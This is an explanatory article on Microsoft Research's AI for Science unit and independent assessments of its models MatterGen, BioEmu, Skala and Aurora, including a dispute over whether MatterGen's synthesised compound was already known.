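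One laboratory, AI Frontiers, did leave Microsoft Research in the reorganisation. By mid-September the laboratory, which works on AI models and agents, had joined Microsoft AI, a separate division. Microsoft Research said that it would continue its work there. John Langford, who had helped to organise AI Frontiers in 2023, left the company after the move. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* quotes him describing the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research". This is the view of one researcher who disagreed with those leaders, but the move does show that Microsoft was willing to take a whole laboratory out of its research division.

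There is no sign that AI for Science went the same way. In late August 2026 Microsoft Research still had the unit's page online under the name "Microsoft Research AI for Science", and the page still opened with the fifth paradigm. That suggests the unit remained in the research division, which would put it under Tsyganskiy, but the page could be out of date. No public source states whether Kruft's unit now reports to Tsyganskiy, Microsoft Science or someone else.

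## How was it received, and did its results bear out the promise?

The launch drew little comment from outside Microsoft. The main news coverage was an IEEE Spectrum interview with Bishop in August 2022, which had no other source. A technology blog shared the interview under the title *AI New Role in Science* (2022) and told its readers to "note" the new unit. No outside scientist seems to have published an assessment in those first months.

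When the interviewer asked about the weaknesses of emulators, Bishop said that they could still need a lot of computing, were typically no more accurate than their training data, and might do badly on cases very different from that data. Outside scientists later found this last weakness in the unit's own models.

Bishop also gave his own account of the unit's work in an interview with Madhumita Murgia, the artificial intelligence editor of the Financial Times. According to The Day After AI's summary of the interview, *Microsoft's AI for Science Lab Accelerates Breakthroughs in Drug Discovery*, he cited TamGen, the unit's drug-design program, as an example of a result. He said it had produced a possible tuberculosis drug that bound to its target 100 times better than earlier compounds.

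Most of the entries on Microsoft Research's list of news about the unit are its own posts and podcasts. The outside items include another interview with Bishop, by The Deep View, and a website's summary of a paper written with Novartis. Independent judgement came mostly from 2025 on, when other scientists began to test the models.

### MatterGen's new compound

MatterGen designs inorganic crystals, a class that includes most battery electrodes, magnets and semiconductors. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it on 607,683 crystal structures from two public databases of DFT calculations. They scrambled each crystal's elements, atomic positions and repeating cell step by step, and trained a network to reverse the scrambling. The trained network turns a random arrangement into a plausible crystal. After a second round of training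 on examples labelled with a property, such as magnetism or stiffness, users can request a particular value of that property.

MatterGen was trained on a simulator's output, as Bishop's fifth paradigm requires, but it generates candidate materials rather than emulating the simulator. The team still used DFT to check the candidates' energies. MatterSim, another of the unit's models, does emulate the simulator by predicting those energies, and it helped filter MatterGen's candidates.

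For the laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues asked for materials with a given bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They set four targets, from 50 to 200 gigapascals (GPa), and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen left 75. The team tried to make four of these, chosen after expert inspection, and succeeded with one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆).

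MatterGen had generated this compound for a target bulk modulus of 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222 GPa. The team measured the sample's stiffness by pressing a fine tip into it, then converted the result to a bulk modulus using a ratio calculated with DFT. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, with a maximum of 169 GPa. Zeni and colleagues took the maximum as their best estimate because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it seem softer than the solid material.

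On that basis they reported a value "within 20%" of the 200 GPa target. The maximum is about 16% below the target, but the average is 21% below it, and even the maximum is 24% below the DFT prediction. They had a sensible reason for choosing the maximum, but the claim depends on that choice. Some press coverage was less accurate. The Decoder reported that the material's properties had matched the predictions "about 80 percent of the time", wrongly implying that there had been many trials.

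The more serious objection is that chemists already knew the compound. In the reanalysis *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026), a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, identifies it with an oxide that other researchers reported in 1971 and whose structure they solved in 1972. The older compound contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while MatterGen's has twice as much chromium as tantalum. In both, the metal atoms occupy the same positions in the same type of crystal.

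The confusion comes from disorder, meaning that different elements share the same sites at random. DFT programs need a definite element at each site, so databases represent a disordered material by several ordered versions. MatterGen also generated an ordered crystal. Zeni and colleagues knew their sample was disordered and had designed a matching program to catch such cases, but they still counted the compound as new. The 1972 structure was in the reference collection they used to check novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of the same compound.

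Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data. The original fit had set the atoms' thermal motion to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate of how much of each metal is present. With realistic values, tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the 33% MatterGen had proposed. Chromium oxide, an impurity, made up about a tenth of the sample by weight, where Zeni and colleagues had found 2%. The new model fits the data much better, though Juelsholt warned that it might be wrong too, because Zeni and colleagues had not described their instrument.

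Juelsholt cites a measurement of 181 GPa for the bulk modulus of the known compound, which dates from 1971. That compound would therefore have been a better choice for a chemist who wanted 200 GPa.

Juelsholt's title states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which is a little too strong, since nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed. But chemists can vary the proportions of two metals in a known series almost without limit, so another composition in the series is a discovery only if it has some special property, and this one had none. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, and they do not appear to have published a reply.

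The objection undermines MatterGen's only laboratory result, but not the rest of the evidence for the model. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among its published proposals except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had flagged as probably disordered. MatterGen also reproduced more than 2,000 crystals that experimenters had already made but that were not in its training data. Those matches are better evidence than a single synthesis would have been that the model can propose materials chemists can make.

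### MatterGen against older methods

Zeni and colleagues reported that the materials MatterGen proposed were more than twice as likely to be stable, unique and new as those from earlier generative models. Part of the gain came from more training data. When they trained it on the same smaller dataset as the earlier models, it still produced 60% more such materials than the best of them.

MatterGen's stability figures depend on what counts as stable. Under the strict definition, a crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made from the same elements has lower energy. Zeni and colleagues also accepted crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above that limit, because chemists can often make such materials. By this looser standard, 75% of MatterGen's structures were stable, but only 3% met the strict definition.

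Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, applied the strict standard and compared MatterGen with two methods that need no generative AI. One was ion exchange, in which a program swaps an element in a known crystal for a chemically similar one. The other paired known crystal structures with random elements. Szymanski and Bartel collected 500 new materials from each method and calculated their energies with DFT.

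| Method | New materials that were stable | Proposals that were new | Proposals with a new type of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 72.4% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 91.8% | 7.2% |
| Random combination | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0% |

Ion exchange found stable new materials three times as often as MatterGen. More training data raised MatterGen's rate to 5.4%, still well below that of ion exchange. MatterGen can generate types of structure that ion exchange cannot, since ion exchange always starts from a known crystal, but none of the new types it generated in this test was stable.

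*LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a larger comparison of 12 generative models, found similar results, using 2,500 structures from most of the models. MatterGen had the highest share of new structures, 70.5%, and the highest share that were both new and nearly stable, 15.8%. Randomly combining elements and known structures scored 14.1% on the second measure. Only two of MatterGen's 2,500 structures were new and met the strict standard for stability, compared with 22 for the best model. The benchmark calculated energies with emulators instead of DFT and tested a version of MatterGen trained on the smaller dataset, so it probably understates what the full model can do.

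The strongest evidence for MatterGen comes from the search for materials with extreme properties. Zeni and colleagues looked for materials with a bulk modulus above 400 GPa, limiting themselves to 180 DFT calculations of the property. They found 106 such materials with MatterGen and 40 by screening known candidates with a neural network. Szymanski and Bartel used MatterGen only without a target property, so their test does not bear on this result.

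### BioEmu and the movement of proteins

BioEmu is the unit's clearest attempt at an emulator. A protein constantly changes shape, and many drugs work by binding to a shape it adopts only some of the time. The usual simulation method, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond takes around a trillion steps. BioEmu instead uses the protein's sequence to generate separate snapshots, which should show each shape in proportion to how often the protein adopts it.

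In *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) trained BioEmu on data that included predicted structures from AlphaFold's database, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations and about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. It is therefore an emulator trained partly on fourth-paradigm data. Noé reports in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* that it generates thousands of structures an hour on one graphics processor and predicts energy differences to within 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).

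An error of 1 kcal/mol is good by the standards of the field, but at room temperature it still changes the predicted ratio between two protein shapes by a factor of about five. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, points out that the 1 kcal/mol figure applies to only two tasks, on proteins similar to those in the training data: comparing the stable shapes found in long simulations, and predicting how a single mutation affects whether the protein stays folded. The figure does not cover how tightly a drug binds.

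*Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent test. The team, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared BioEmu with simulations of 50 proteins. BioEmu matched which parts were flexible in 39 of them, and did about as well at showing which parts move together and which touch. This is a useful result for a biologist who wants a quick picture of how a protein moves.

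BioEmu did worse at predicting how often each shape occurs. Zha and colleagues tested it on ten proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them. BioEmu found both shapes in nine, but it favoured the bound shape even though the binding molecule was absent and the other shape should have been more stable. The structures in AlphaFold's database had the same bias, so the team suspected that BioEmu had kept it from its first stage of training. In three proteins linked to cancer, BioEmu also could not distinguish mutations that drive the disease from harmless ones. Its training on mutations had dealt mainly with whether a protein unfolds, but these mutations shift the balance between folded shapes.

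Other users had mixed results. In *DyProL*, a 2026 study of how proteins bind DNA and RNA, BioEmu covered the bound and unbound shapes of two example proteins better than three rival generators did. On ten artificially designed proteins in *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026), its overlap with reference simulations was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for a fresh simulation. BioEmu did worst on disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape. In *GeoGraph* (2025), its predictions for 100 of these were less accurate than guessing the average every time, though the researchers called the experiment small and did not consider the comparison fair.

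These results are hard to judge overall because researchers have not agreed on how to test such models. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025), a review that calls BioEmu the largest effort of its kind, warns that a model can score well on a test of finding known protein shapes even if it also produces false ones.

The unit released results for a successor to BioEmu in November 2026. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single proteins to complexes that include DNA, RNA and drug molecules, and added a mode that predicts how a structure will change over a chosen time. For proteins and protein complexes, BioEmu2 found around half of the states that an equally large molecular dynamics sample would be expected to contain. Its energy errors, measured only for the states it found, were between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol.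 The original BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because the team has not yet trained the new model on the stability measurements. Gastegger and colleagues describe several abilities, particularly the prediction of slow changes, as experimental.

### Skala and Aurora

Skala aims to get accurate results with less computation by using a neural network to supply the one term in density functional theory (DFT) whose formula nobody knows. Giulia Luise and colleagues at the unit trained it on energies from slower and more accurate methods, and published the first version in June 2025. They reported an average error of about 1 kcal/mol, the level chemists call "chemical accuracy", on a standard test of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms. On a broader collection of chemical problems, they reported a weighted error of 3.9 kcal/mol, against 3.2 for the best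 conventional rival, which takes more computation.

Like an emulator, Skala learns from computationally demanding calculations. But chemists still run DFT, with Skala inside it, so Skala makes the simulator more accurate rather than replacing it. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of emulators trained on DFT, which is that they inherit its errors.

Aurora, the weather model, comes closer to replacing its simulators. Cristian Bodnar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in May 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, some from simulations and some from reconstructions of past weather that combine a simulator with observations. They then adapted it to separate tasks. It beat the leading numerical models on 92% of the measures for ten-day weather forecasts, 86% for ocean waves and 74% for air pollution. It also predicted tropical cyclone tracks up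 to five days ahead better than seven forecasting centres.

Each of these forecasts takes far less computation than a conventional one, so of the four systems, Aurora best supports Bishop's promise. It still relies on conventional weather services to turn observations into a description of the current atmosphere, which it uses as its starting point.

### General-purpose models and untested ideas

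Bishop's 2022 argument was about networks built for particular scientific tasks. ChatGPT came out less than five months later, and general-purpose models have since become capable of scientific work.

Bishop told the Financial Times that his first encounter with GPT-4 was "like the hairs on the back of my neck standing up", and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. According to The Day After AI's summary of the interview, he expected emulators in particular to bring notable advances over the next two to five years.

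Both views can be right, because the two kinds of model do different jobs. A general-purpose model can work through a derivation, write a program or choose what to calculate next. An emulator answers one type of question millions of times with very little computation, and a general-purpose model can use it as a tool. The launch argument left out the general-purpose model's job of choosing the questions and acting on the answers.

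Microsoft now sells Microsoft Discovery, a platform on which AI agents help with research. It announced the platform in May 2025 (Wiggers, 2025, *Microsoft wants to tap AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, TechCrunch). The company said the platform could handle some scientific workloads "end-to-end".

Faster prediction also leaves scientists with more ideas than they can test. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Respondents said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work. Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

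Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, argues in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) that the limit on science is the time and cost of experiments, and that "it does not help if AI gives you a vastly bigger haystack". MatterGen's laboratory test fits this description, since the model generated 32,768 candidates and the chemists tried to make four of them.

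The survey shows what researchers believe about their own work, and one of its sponsors sells AI to researchers. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output. In the physical sciences that check is often an experiment, and Codreanu expects people to keep doing such checks in the short and medium term even if the models become very good.
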